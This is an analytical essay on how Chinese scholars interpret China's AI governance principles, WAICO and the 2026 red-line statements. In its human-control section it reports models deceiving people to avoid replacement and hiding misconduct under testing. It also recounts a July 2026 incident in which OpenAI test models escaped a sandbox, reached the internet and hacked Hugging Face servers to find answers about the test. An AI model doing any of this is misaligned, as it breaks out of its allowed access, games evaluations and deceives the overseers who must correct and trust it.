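# How Chinese experts interpret China's global AI governance principles

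## The principles and the people who explain them

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a short statement of principles on how countries should develop and govern artificial intelligence. China's president, Xi Jinping, announced it in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for partners in the Belt and Road infrastructure program. It is not binding and contains no thresholds, deadlines or penalties, and the government offers its clauses as suggestions to other states. But China has kept it as the base text for later proposals, and China (2025) submitted the Initiative's Chinese text as its contribution to a November 2025 meeting of a UN commission on science and technology. The wording is so general that its meaning depends heavily on who explains it, and university experts with official ties have done much of the explaining.

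### What the Initiative contains

The official English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, has a preamble and eleven clauses. The first sets out a people-centered approach (以人为本), in which AI should increase human well-being "on the premise of ensuring social security" and with respect for people's rights and interests. "Social security" here means the safety of society, not pensions. The clause does not specify what a developer would have to do differently.

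Under the second clause, on sovereignty, anyone who supplies AI products to another country should obey that country's laws. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another state's "social systems and social order". The third clause, on AI for good (智能向善), calls for respect for international law, for joint action against misuse by terrorists and organized crime, and for major countries to be "prudent and responsible" about military AI. It also ties AI to the common human values of peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom.

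The main political demand, in the fourth clause, is that every state, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. China wants countries to share knowledge and open-source their technology, and it opposes "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The drafters named no country, but it is hard to read the passage as aimed at anyone but the United States, which had just tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China, as Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023) noted a few weeks later.

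On safety, China proposes testing AI according to its level of risk and managing it in tiers. It says developers should make sure that AI "always remains under human control" and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The clause does not define control or assign anyone to inspect the systems. Other clauses cover privacy, discrimination, ethics review, decisions by consensus and the use of AI tools to govern AI. In the last clause, China calls for developing countries to have more say and get more help, and supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. It does not commit to any particular body or powers, and elsewhere in the text it recommends a "gradual approach".

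### What came after

Four later texts matter most for the interpretations:

- 26 July 2025, the Action Plan. The World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, adopted it on the day that Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organization there, according to Cao (2025), in *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance*. The thirteen actions in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) add practical work: computing infrastructure, shared datasets, energy standards, and platforms for countries to recognize each other's safety assessments. China also backed two UN mechanisms, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
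- 1 September 2025, the Global Governance Initiative. It concerns international governance in general. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) gives it five core concepts (sovereign equality, international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centered approach and real results) and places AI among the areas in urgent need of rules. The AI principles thereby became one part of a wider complaint, that existing institutions underrepresent the Global South.
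- 16 July 2026, the WAICO agreement. It added an institution, with its seat in Shanghai.
- 17 July 2026, Xi's speech at that year's Shanghai conference. Xi restated the principles as four points and attached pledges to them.

Xi (2026) makes four points in *Full text*. The first is openness, meaning that countries should share technology, encourage open source and spread AI through their industries. The second is security. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a standard Chinese objection to American export controls. The third is that AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations. The fourth is governance, where Xi called for a recognized role for the United Nations, a framework based on consensus "at an early date", and help for the Global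 South.

Few of the principles were new. The third point gave culture more space than the Initiative had, and near the end Xi spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control", a term absent from the 2023 text. The pledges were more concrete. Over five years China is to offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programs and seminars, set up AI application centers with six regional groupings, including the African Union and BRICS, and enable 30 countries to use an AI weather-warning system. Ministries released companion plans on the same day. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes one that covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open source, and CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* describes another on ethics.

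WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization. According to the summary of its agreement in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, members follow the purposes of the UN Charter, adhere to the people-centered principle and promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the objectives. Twenty-nine countries signed on the first day, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The list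 includes neither the United States nor any member of the European Union.

Eight more countries, including Iran, Viet Nam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the ministry counted 38 founding members. The earlier figure of 29 plus these eight makes 37, and the ministry did not say whether the 29 included China. By then China had become the first to ratify, but the ministry's spokesman said China was still working to bring the organization into operation, Cao Jiayue and Sun Nan (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

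These texts conflict somewhat. In the September 2025 concept paper, China denied any wish to "create another framework outside the current international system". Ten months later it founded WAICO, an AI organization that is not a UN body. The WAICO agreement's references to the UN Charter and Guterres's presence at the signing help to make the conflict less stark, but the experts who interpret the principles have also had to address it.

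### The interpreters

Xue Lan has the most official standing of the scholars. Xue is dean of both Schwarzman College and the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and advises China's cabinet as a counsellor of the State Council. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) also lists Xue as a member of the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration. Xue earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon in the United States, then taught at George Washington University before returning to China in 1996, according to SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025), a conference biography from Singapore.

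Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, led a group of academics who published a model AI law for China in 2024. She was one of two Chinese experts on the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN secretary-general set up in October 2023 to propose options for international governance. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) states that the body's members served in a personal capacity, but Zhang told Global Times that she felt honored "to represent China".

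The other was Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics and safety. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025) also lists Zeng as a member of the national AI governance committee and of expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization. Zeng has recently changed employers. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, 2026), a January dialogue in the party newspaper People's Daily, lists Zeng as a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. By July, Zeng was a chair professor at Renmin University and still dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

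Andrew Yao is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest honor, in 2000 for work on the theory of computation. He holds doctorates from Harvard and the University of Illinois. He left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004, and later gave up his American citizenship and became a full member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2024 he became the first dean of Tsinghua's College of AI.

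Fu Ying is a former diplomat who studied English in Beijing. She served as ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom and as a vice foreign minister, then chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. In retirement she founded a center on international security at Tsinghua, where she writes about AI and China's relations with the United States. Neither she nor Yao sat on the UN advisory body.

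### Expert interpretation as a genre

When a Chinese agency issues a rule or a plan, it often invites scholars to explain what the text responds to and how to carry it out. These explanations are called expert interpretations (专家解读). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, posts them under that label next to its regulations. State media commission most of the interpretations of texts on global governance, usually as interviews or signed columns and often without the label.

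Many of the scholars' commentaries appear in the weeks after a major text is released. Liang (2025) explained the Action Plan three weeks after its release in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for Xinhua. Liang Zheng is vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads. China Policy's *GGI concept paper released*, a summary of the September 2025 paper, noted that the first scholar commentary was already out. After Xi's speech of July 2026, state television featured a Fudan University scholar in CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026). The overseas edition of People's Daily ran a series that put the questions Xi had asked in the speech to scholars, one at a time. The third installment, *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* (2026), asks how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. One of its respondents works at a foreign ministry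 think tank.

A scholar who accepts such an invitation is explaining a decision the leadership has already made. Calling a principle mistaken would mean criticizing Xi in a party newspaper, and several of these scholars hold advisory posts that depend on official trust. They therefore differ in which clauses they emphasize and which they pass over. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, a long Global Times feature (Chen and Gu, 2026), opens with Xi's questions and goes on to patents, factories, chips and phones. The risks that Zhu Xufeng, a Tsinghua dean, raises in it are content security and data security. Three months earlier, the Tsinghua institute I-AIIG (2026) itself reported, Xue and Zeng had spoken on Capitol Hill at a meeting on existential risks from AI convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. The speakers at the meeting and those in the feature did not contradict each other.

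Experts sometimes disagree without naming an opponent. In November 2026 Zeng told the state news site Guangming Online that the idea of a balance between development and safety needs correcting, because the two should advance together. Xing (2026), in *曾毅：安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得*, attributes the idea only to "a view", so only readers who know the official texts would notice that Zeng was correcting anyone. Li Qiang had called for consensus on such a balance in Shanghai in July 2025, by Cao's account, and Zhu used the same word in the Global Times feature. Zeng's own position is close to the "equal emphasis on development and security" in the Initiative's preamble.

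The experts warn about AI's dangers at home as well as abroad. Guancha, a Chinese news site, reported that Zeng told a forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction has always existed. Xue also discussed the risks of AI with People's Daily in late July 2026, in an interview that the newsletter Pekingnology introduced to English readers. Experts are allowed to discuss these risks, but it is much harder to find an argument that the government has failed to act on its own principles.

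A single interpretation is weak evidence of what an expert privately believes, because the outlet chose the question and the speaker, and an editor may have cut whatever is missing. A view that an expert repeats to different audiences is stronger evidence. Zeng has done this with his fear of extinction, so it looks sincere, but some caution is still needed because a warning to American senators that ends in a call for cooperation also suits Chinese diplomacy.

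*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with superintelligent AI, cites the Initiative and the Action Plan alongside press coverage of a Chinese expert's warning. These sources deserve different weights, because the official texts record positions the state has taken, while an expert's commentary shows an interpretation that officials are content to see in print. If the expert advises the government, the commentary may also reflect a debate inside it, though outsiders can seldom tell. Such commentary has not been a reliable guide to later policy. In November 2023, Zhang told Global Times that it was too early to say what kind of international regulator countries could build, and that mechanisms under the United Nations were most likely to win consensus. That was a fair reading of the Initiative's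 last clause, but it did not anticipate the separate organization that Li Qiang proposed twenty months later.

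## Equal rights and shared development: Xue Lan, Tsinghua and Zhang Linghan

Xue Lan and several colleagues at Tsinghua University read the principles mainly as a demand for fairness between countries. A few states and companies hold most of the world's computing power, data and advanced models, and Xue and his colleagues think those few should not also write the rules. Xue and Chen (2026), in *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, argue that all countries, whatever their wealth and technology, have an equal right to take part in making the rules, and that a technological lead should not become a permanent lead in governance. Chen Ying works at a research center on Xi Jinping's political thought, and the article appeared in People's Daily, so it is close to an official reading. Zhang Linghan reaches a similar position from a legal perspective,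 but puts more weight on the equality of sovereign states and less on aid.

### Xue's four problems

Xue gave the fullest account in an October 2026 essay, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (roughly, "Global AI governance: current state and opportunities"). Xue writes that the debate has moved from whether to govern AI to who defines the rules and how to enforce them, and identifies four structural obstacles.

One is fragmentation. The UN, a series of AI summits, regional bodies and industry groups all work on AI with little coordination, and Xue thinks none has achieved much. The UN has legitimacy but lacks the resources to carry out what it agrees, and its procedures may be too slow for the technology. After four rounds, the summits are still only forums for discussion. Companies that regulate themselves can move quickly but are not accountable to the public. Xue thinks AI governance lacks a "middle layer"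 (中间层) with both legitimacy and the capacity to act, and regards WAICO as an important step toward creating one.

Division between the great powers makes this worse. Without naming the United States, Xue describes technological leaders that treat AI as a race, deregulate at home, and use export controls and "full-stack" AI exports to tie other countries to their own technology. Xue calls this a technological blockade presented as governance. Xue also criticizes the European Union for agreeing to postpone its AI Act's obligations on high-risk systems to the end of 2027, and concludes that most economies retreat when regulation threatens their competitiveness, but does not discuss whether China would do the same.

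Xue includes language in the intelligence divide, along with chips and talent. Large models learn mostly from English and a few other languages, so other cultures risk "being defined" (被定义) by outsiders, which Xue considers worse than lacking a voice. Xue sees the growing demand for "sovereign AI", meaning systems a country controls itself, as a defensive reaction to technological colonialism.

The last problem is that safety principles lack technical backing. National safety institutes have divided into blocs and use different tests, so one country cannot check another's conclusion about the same model. Restrictions on exchanges have also disrupted joint research. Xue calls this lack of technical backing a matter of survival now that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, can find software vulnerabilities by itself on a large scale.

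Xue's essay groups these global concerns under three headings rather than pairing them one by one with the four points of Xi's July speech. For the need for comprehensive governance, Xue offers all four points together, as mutually supporting views on development, security, values and governance. For inclusive development, the essay points to WAICO and the pledges in the speech. For common security, it points to Xi's second point, including Xi's objection to overstretching the concept of national security.

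The four points best fit the problem of the intelligence divide, where China has made specific promises. They fit great-power rivalry poorly, because objecting to an overstretched idea of national security gives Washington no new reason to relax its controls. None of them provides a test that a laboratory could run on a model, a gap that Xue's own proposals partly fill.

### What WAICO should do

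Xue wants WAICO to begin with two tasks. One is mutual recognition of safety tests. Members would agree on methods and accept each other's results, so that developers need not repeat the same test in every country. Xue thinks mutual recognition has the widest international support and carries manageable political risk. The other task is to set up WAICO's first working groups, which would deal with AI-assisted design of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control.

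Xue does not say who would approve the laboratories or what would happen to a model that failed. A bigger difficulty is that the United States has not joined WAICO, although Xue said in the July interview that Pekingnology translated that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to build large models at the frontier. An agreement among WAICO's members would therefore not bind the developer of Mythos, the model Xue cites to show how urgent the matter is.

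The other task is large-scale training built on open-weight models. Xue thinks the popularity of Chinese models gives China an advantage here and that the results would be easy to count. Xue and Chen put cumulative downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. Downloads are a sign of reach but a poor measure of capacity, since they do not show whether anyone learned to adapt the models or kept using them.

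Xue would divide the remaining work into layers. The UN would be the main channel and concentrate on core functions such as capacity building. Standards organizations and national research institutes would handle technical standards and the recognition of tests, while great powers and small groups of states would negotiate the most sensitive issues. The layers need what Xue calls "interface rules" (接口规则). For example, if a standards body adopts a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, someone still has to decide whether the UN process recognizes that test. Someone also has to decide how a bargain between two great powers becomes a rule for everyone else. Xue warns that without such rules, layering would only add to the fragmentation.

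The scheme's layers omit WAICO, however. The scheme assigns capacity building to the UN and test recognition to the standards bodies, the same two tasks that Xue gives WAICO. Interface rules might resolve the overlap, but Xue has so far only posed the questions that those rules would have to address.

This matters for the dispute over whether WAICO competes with the UN. Xue told People's Daily that the idea of WAICO replacing the UN in some areas is "a complete misconception". He argued that the UN, with its 193 members, can put moral pressure on a state that ignores its decisions, while WAICO would help turn ideas into action. By October he was blunter about the UN's weaknesses but made the same claim. If the UN supplies the legitimacy and WAICO puts UN principles into practice, the Shanghai organization will in effect decide much of what those principles mean.

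There is some evidence of cooperation with the UN. China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026) notes that countries signed the WAICO agreement only days after the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Caixin's *U.N. Officials Urge Multilateral AI Rules to Avert Economic Divide* (2026) reports that UN officials at a Shanghai forum the day after the signing urged countries to govern AI through multilateral mechanisms. But according to *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026), Zhang told state television that she expected WAICO's members to cooperate in making rules as well as in developing technology and products. If WAICO writes its own rules, it will be harder to present as a complement to the UN.

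### From an equal right to aid and export controls

These scholars conclude from the Initiative's clause on equal rights to develop and use AI that richer countries should help the Global South and that the United States should loosen its controls on chips.

The argument for aid starts from the point that a right is worth little to a country that lacks the means to exercise it. Xue and Chen cite an International Monetary Fund index of readiness for AI, on which developed countries scored 0.68 in April 2024, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. Nearly 2.6 billion people were offline at the end of that year. Xue traces the problem to weak education, research and infrastructure, and so prefers training to handing over finished products. Xue and Chen describe such help as an international public good, which roughly means something one country supplies and many can use. Open-weight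 models fit that description well, because one country's copy does not use up another's. Training places do not fit it, because each can go to only one person, and China's pledge comes to 1,000 a year for the whole developing world.

Two vice deans of Xue's institute add reasons for putting development first. Liang (2025), in *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation*, argues that past industrial revolutions succeeded because technologies were widely adopted, not merely invented. Poorer countries can therefore gain a great deal without building frontier models. Xiao Qian (2026), in *China's vision for global AI governance*, writes that uses in health, farming and education are often more immediate for the Global South than debates about frontier models. Citing a UN scientific panel, Xiao adds that the divide now concerns who can shape AI's future as well as who has access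 to it.

The same premise supports the case against export controls. If the right depends on having the means, then a state that withholds chips or computing power interferes with it. Xiao accordingly lists export controls on advanced chips among the causes of new digital divides. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft paper by Xue's institute and the technology company Alibaba, go further and call for talent, capital and technology to flow freely, with non-discriminatory access to markets. This extends the right from poor countries to companies, and Alibaba stood to benefit.

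This second argument is weaker. A right to develop AI plainly means that others should not forbid it, but that alone does not oblige them to sell their best chips, and none of these scholars gives a further argument that they must. Xiao accepts that every country has legitimate security concerns, so the dispute becomes how much restriction is excessive, and Xiao offers no way to measure that. Xiao also counts data localization as a barrier, but China itself reviews some data before it can leave the country, and Gu and colleagues list those rules among the foundations of Chinese AI governance. Advanced chips also do not seem to be the first need of the least developed countries, where only 35 percent of people use the internet.

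In November 2023 Zhang described China as still a follower in the AI industry, and Gu and colleagues found it behind the United States in talent, models and computing power. The clause then supported China's own claim for access. By 2026 Xue placed China in the leading group, and the clause had become a reason for China to give others access.

### Zhang Linghan's legal reading

Zhang made one of the earliest comparisons between the Initiative and a Western-led text. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, China joined the United States and European governments in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks. Zhang told Global Times that the Declaration mirrored the Initiative's people-centered approach, its commitment to fairness and non-discrimination, and its principle of sovereign equality. She took the overlap as a sign of common needs. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI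 Governance*, a guest column from the same autumn, Huang instead saw China as mirroring British and American proposals on testing and risk management. More likely, both sides drew on existing principles, since a Chinese expert committee had published principles on fairness, privacy and control in 2019, and international bodies had principles of their own.

She also gave a safety reason for countries to develop models in their own languages. A model that works mainly in English may mistranslate what a user means, and the risk grows the further the user's language is from English. This strengthens Xue's concern about culture, because engineers can test for mistranslation.

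Zhang's work on the UN advisory body is weaker evidence of her views. The body's members expressed broad but not unanimous agreement with its final report, and the United Nations did not expect any member to endorse every point.

Zhang (2024), in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?"), describes AI as a key field of international competition over both technology and rules. She wants a law that promotes development, suits Chinese conditions and prepares the country to cooperate and compete abroad. The draft by Zhang and Yang, in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, reflects this emphasis on development in that it would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases. It would also make developers, providers and users liable for misuse in specified situations. The draft remains a scholars' proposal. According to Legal 500's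 *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the legislature included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft.

By 2026 Zhang was presenting China's gradual approach as something other countries could learn from. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) traces the rules from recommendation algorithms in 2022 through synthetic media, generative AI and content labels to this year's measures on chatbots that imitate human companions. Each time, regulators acted on a concrete problem and built on earlier rules. Zhang considers it a strength that regulators respond to observable risks "rather than hypothetical future scenarios". Three months later, Xue told People's Daily that advance preparation is essential, because experience with old problems is no guide to new ones. The two views can be reconciled, since Zhang was writing mostly about services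 inside China and Xue about global risks. Still, a country that copied Zhang's method would have little in place for dangers that had not yet appeared.

She has also worked on comparing countries' AI rules. China Daily's *Conference emphasizes need to bolster cross-border AI governance* (2025) reports the launch of a global map of these rules at a forum that her university co-hosted. A second version followed in July 2026. The map has no legal force, but negotiators need to know where existing rules differ before they can make them compatible.

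### Doubts about the rules and the motives

Some of the doubts come from inside China. People's Daily interviewed Xue together with Tang Shiqi of Peking University and Song Guoyou of Fudan University. Tracking People's Daily published a translation, *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. It is undated, but the same issue covers a law passed in March 2026 that was to take effect on 1 July, so the interview dates from between March and June, before countries signed the WAICO agreement.

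Tang said that AI lacks a clear "governance anchor point" because computing power, algorithms, data and models are harder to observe than trade or the climate. Governments also disagree about cross-border data, content review and the powers of regulators. Song thought the technology was still too unsettled for governments to fix priorities and detailed rules. Song added that some less developed countries were not very enthusiastic about joint governance because they had not yet felt AI's impact. This is hard to reconcile with the picture of a Global South pressing for a say. Xue agreed that countries had reached no consensus on red lines and faced a "maze of rules".

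All three supported the principles and a central role for the UN, but they questioned how soon anyone could put the principles into practice. Notably, the party's newspaper printed these doubts. The number of countries that have since joined WAICO suggests more interest than Song described, at least when membership may bring training and technology. Tang's objection still stands, because WAICO was not yet operating in November and nobody knows whether its members can agree on content or data.

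Outside critics focus more on China's motives. Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, thought the Initiative might be "a bid for Beijing to build influence" among developing countries while resisting American chip controls. Huang pointed out that China had endorsed a 2021 UNESCO text calling for an end to mass surveillance, which would have ruled out some of China's own practices. An editor's note in the column called China's appeal for open source awkward, because its internet regulator had recently blocked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But Huang also found the case for including poorer countries powerful, and urged Western governments to offer them safe access to AI.

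Chinese authors writing for domestic readers often treat influence as a legitimate aim. A June 2026 commentary in the Shanghai outlet 上观新闻 is titled *AI全球治理，中国要成为规则制定者* ("In global AI governance, China must become a rule-maker"). In his October essay, Xue describes China's supply of safety governance and public goods while others cut back as a strategic choice of timing. He also says that cooperation with the Global South will build support for Chinese proposals. So Huang was right about influence, though a country can seek influence and still make a fair demand. A better test would be whether WAICO's smaller members can change or reject what China proposes.

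The sovereignty clause opposes AI that manipulates opinion or interferes in internal affairs. Huang linked China's opposition to officials' fear of losing control after the release of ChatGPT. The clause could protect a small country from foreign propaganda, but it could also help a government censor its own citizens. CGAIG's *Interview with Karman Lucero* (2025), published by a research center at Fudan, warns that demands for national values and digital sovereignty in AI may deepen global fragmentation, the first problem on Xue's list. Countries would find it easier to agree on common tests if the tests covered weapons and hacking but not what political content a model may produce.

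Xue concedes much of the critics' point about markets. Asked in July what China's AI industry stood to gain, Xue replied that "the benefits flow both ways". Chinese companies, Xue said, could deploy systems and build infrastructure abroad on market terms, and bring home new applications that other countries had developed. That is a reasonable defense of trade, but the recipients may still become dependent. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*, from the Mexican university UDLAP's Observatorio Global, describes countries choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models. Without naming any country, Tang warned in People's Daily against AI powers exporting models and cloud services with built-in values that create new forms of dependency.

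Xue objects to American full-stack exports because they lock the buyer in, and the same objection could apply to Chinese firms. Open-weight models carry less of this risk, since a country that has downloaded one can keep running and modifying it whatever the supplier does. But the infrastructure Xue expects Chinese companies to build would be much harder to replace.

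## Keeping AI under human control: Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao and the official texts

The principles can also be read as, above all, a promise that AI will stay safe and under human control. Zeng Yi argues this more openly than almost any other Chinese scientist with official posts. Andrew Yao has contributed less directly, by joining foreign colleagues in a series of statements that would define "control" in a way that can be tested. The Initiative contains no such definition.

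### Zeng Yi's warning

Zeng gave the warning about extinction at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026. According to Guancha, Zeng's reason was that nobody has yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. Zeng also said that no one will ever build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, and concluded that people should never let AI make their decisions. In Zeng's view, loss of control begins when people hand their responsibility over to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

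The argument does not fully support that conclusion. People rely on aircraft autopilots and medical devices that nobody can prove perfectly safe, because they can measure the failure rate and limit the damage. Zeng's rule makes more sense for decisions that cannot be undone, or for failures that would leave nobody able to correct them.

In the January dialogue in People's Daily, Zeng distinguished two kinds of future AI. Artificial general intelligence would be a tool for processing information, with abilities close to or equal to a person's. Superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and be close to a living being, with its own consciousness. Zeng cited research in which current models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid misconduct when they noticed they were being tested. In a much more capable system, even a small mismatch with human values could be catastrophic.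 Zeng therefore wanted safety to be the "first principle" of superintelligence, and thought it better to slow down a little than to rush. China Daily published an English version of the dialogue, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline.

The danger Zeng describes does not depend on consciousness, since a system without awareness could still outperform people and pursue the wrong goal. An incident in July 2026 came close to showing this. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger unreleased one, with some safeguards lowered and no direct internet access. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the website of the Party journal Qiushi, Zhong Yan (2026) writes that the models exploited a flaw to reach the internet, identified Hugging Face as a possible source of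 material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. OpenAI attributed the behavior to the models focusing too narrowly on their goal.

Days later, at a science association's forum in Beijing, Zeng gave a different reason for thinking that many AI risks have yet to appear. His team had listed 176 types of harmful human behavior and found fewer than 30 of them in current large models, according to *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (China News Service, 2026). Zeng calls AI a mirror of human society because models learn from what people have written.

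The number is hard to interpret. The other 146 or more types may appear in more capable models, the tested models may never have learned them, or the tests may have failed to bring them out. The news report does not identify the models or the tests. The count also excludes any harmful behavior with no human counterpart, which would be the hardest kind to anticipate.

### Teaching a machine to care

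Zeng's remedy is to combine external rules with the model's own moral judgment. At the same forum, he said developers should give models the capacity for self-perception, perspective-taking and empathy so that they form such judgments. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain how this might work in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*.

Zeng and colleagues start from a weakness in the usual way of aligning AI, or getting it to act on human intentions and values. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. This stops working once the model understands more than its raters. Researchers have tried using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and in one experiment a GPT-2-level supervisor brought out much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng and colleagues object that a superintelligence might deceive such a supervisor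 or see no reason to keep learning from it.

The external part of their plan is a cycle in which automated tests check for differences between a model's values and people's, methods for interpreting the model's internal workings locate the cause, and developers correct it. People make the final decisions, and the safeguards change as the system becomes more capable.

For the inner part, a system must first acquire a sense of self, which includes perceiving its own body, remembering its experiences and recognizing how its actions affect others. It can then learn to infer what others think and feel, and to respond to their suffering as if it were its own. Zeng and colleagues expect moral intuition, and later moral reasoning, to grow out of this, much as they believe human morality grew out of mammals' care for their young. They want developers to start now, as one would with a child, while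 AI is still controllable.

All of this is a proposal, and the paper contains no experiment. Its support for the inner part comes from two earlier studies in which members of the same team built agents that put others first in dilemmas where their interests conflicted. Such studies can show that engineers can produce altruistic behavior, but not that the behavior would last as a system became far more intelligent than its makers, or that there is any concern behind it.

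Zeng and colleagues also warn that a model good at reading minds is better at manipulating people. Their plan therefore depends on empathy developing along with understanding, but the paper has no worked-out test for telling real empathy from a convincing imitation. The OpenAI incident partly supports Zeng, since an outside barrier failed and the models had no reason of their own to stop. But a better barrier might have been enough, and engineers know much more about building barriers than about building empathy.

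For the outside rules, Zeng also wants an efficient international institution with the power to carry out its decisions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues propose a UN-centered system in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report to which Zhang Linghan also contributed. They note that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Wider use of AI and more press coverage must explain some of that rise, so it is poor evidence that individual systems have become more dangerous.

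### Andrew Yao and the red lines

Yao has made his best-known statements on extreme risks jointly with others. In October 2023, the same month as the Initiative, he, Xue Lan and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among more than twenty people who wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and asked large companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics.

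Yao also started the International Dialogues on AI Safety that month, with Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua. The scientists have since met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*. The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

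- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

Evaluators can check some of these fairly directly, for instance by seeing whether a model can copy itself to another machine. "Unduly" is harder to measure. Chinese companies' plans are already putting pressure on the line on self-improvement. In the interview that Pekingnology translated, Xue said that AI must never reach the stage of improving itself without human engineers. Yet *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI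 scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Both companies could avoid crossing the line by having engineers approve each step, but that would give humans little control if the engineers no longer understood what they were approving.

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked governments to support research on how states could verify one another's safety claims. The Shanghai statement of July 2025, which Yao and Hinton signed, went furthest on control. Its signatories cited evidence that some models already try to deceive their developers. They wanted developers to test powerful models before release, submit them to outside evaluation and show governments why they were safe, then monitor them and be able to shut them down. They also wanted countries to agree on red lines for AI behaviour that take into account what a system can do and what it tends to do. National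 safety authorities would agree on common tests and verification methods through an international coordinating body.

This would provide the inspection that the Initiative leaves out. But the signatories are scientists and cannot commit their governments. The hardest problem is both political and technical, because a state would have to let outsiders learn enough about its most valuable models to trust an inspection's results.

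The London statement of April 2026 is mostly about misuse. The participants predicted that attackers with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to put those thresholds in a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises. They thought delay was especially important for open-weight models, which can't be withdrawn once released. They also wanted leading countries to develop their own capacity to evaluate models for cyber and biological risks, and to require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

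The London statement mentions loss of control only as one of the later risks that cyberattacks should warn of. Three months later, OpenAI's models carried out a real cyberattack that nobody had ordered, so the incident involved both risks. The prediction about poorly resourced attackers runs until April 2027.

### From a safety framework to Qiushi

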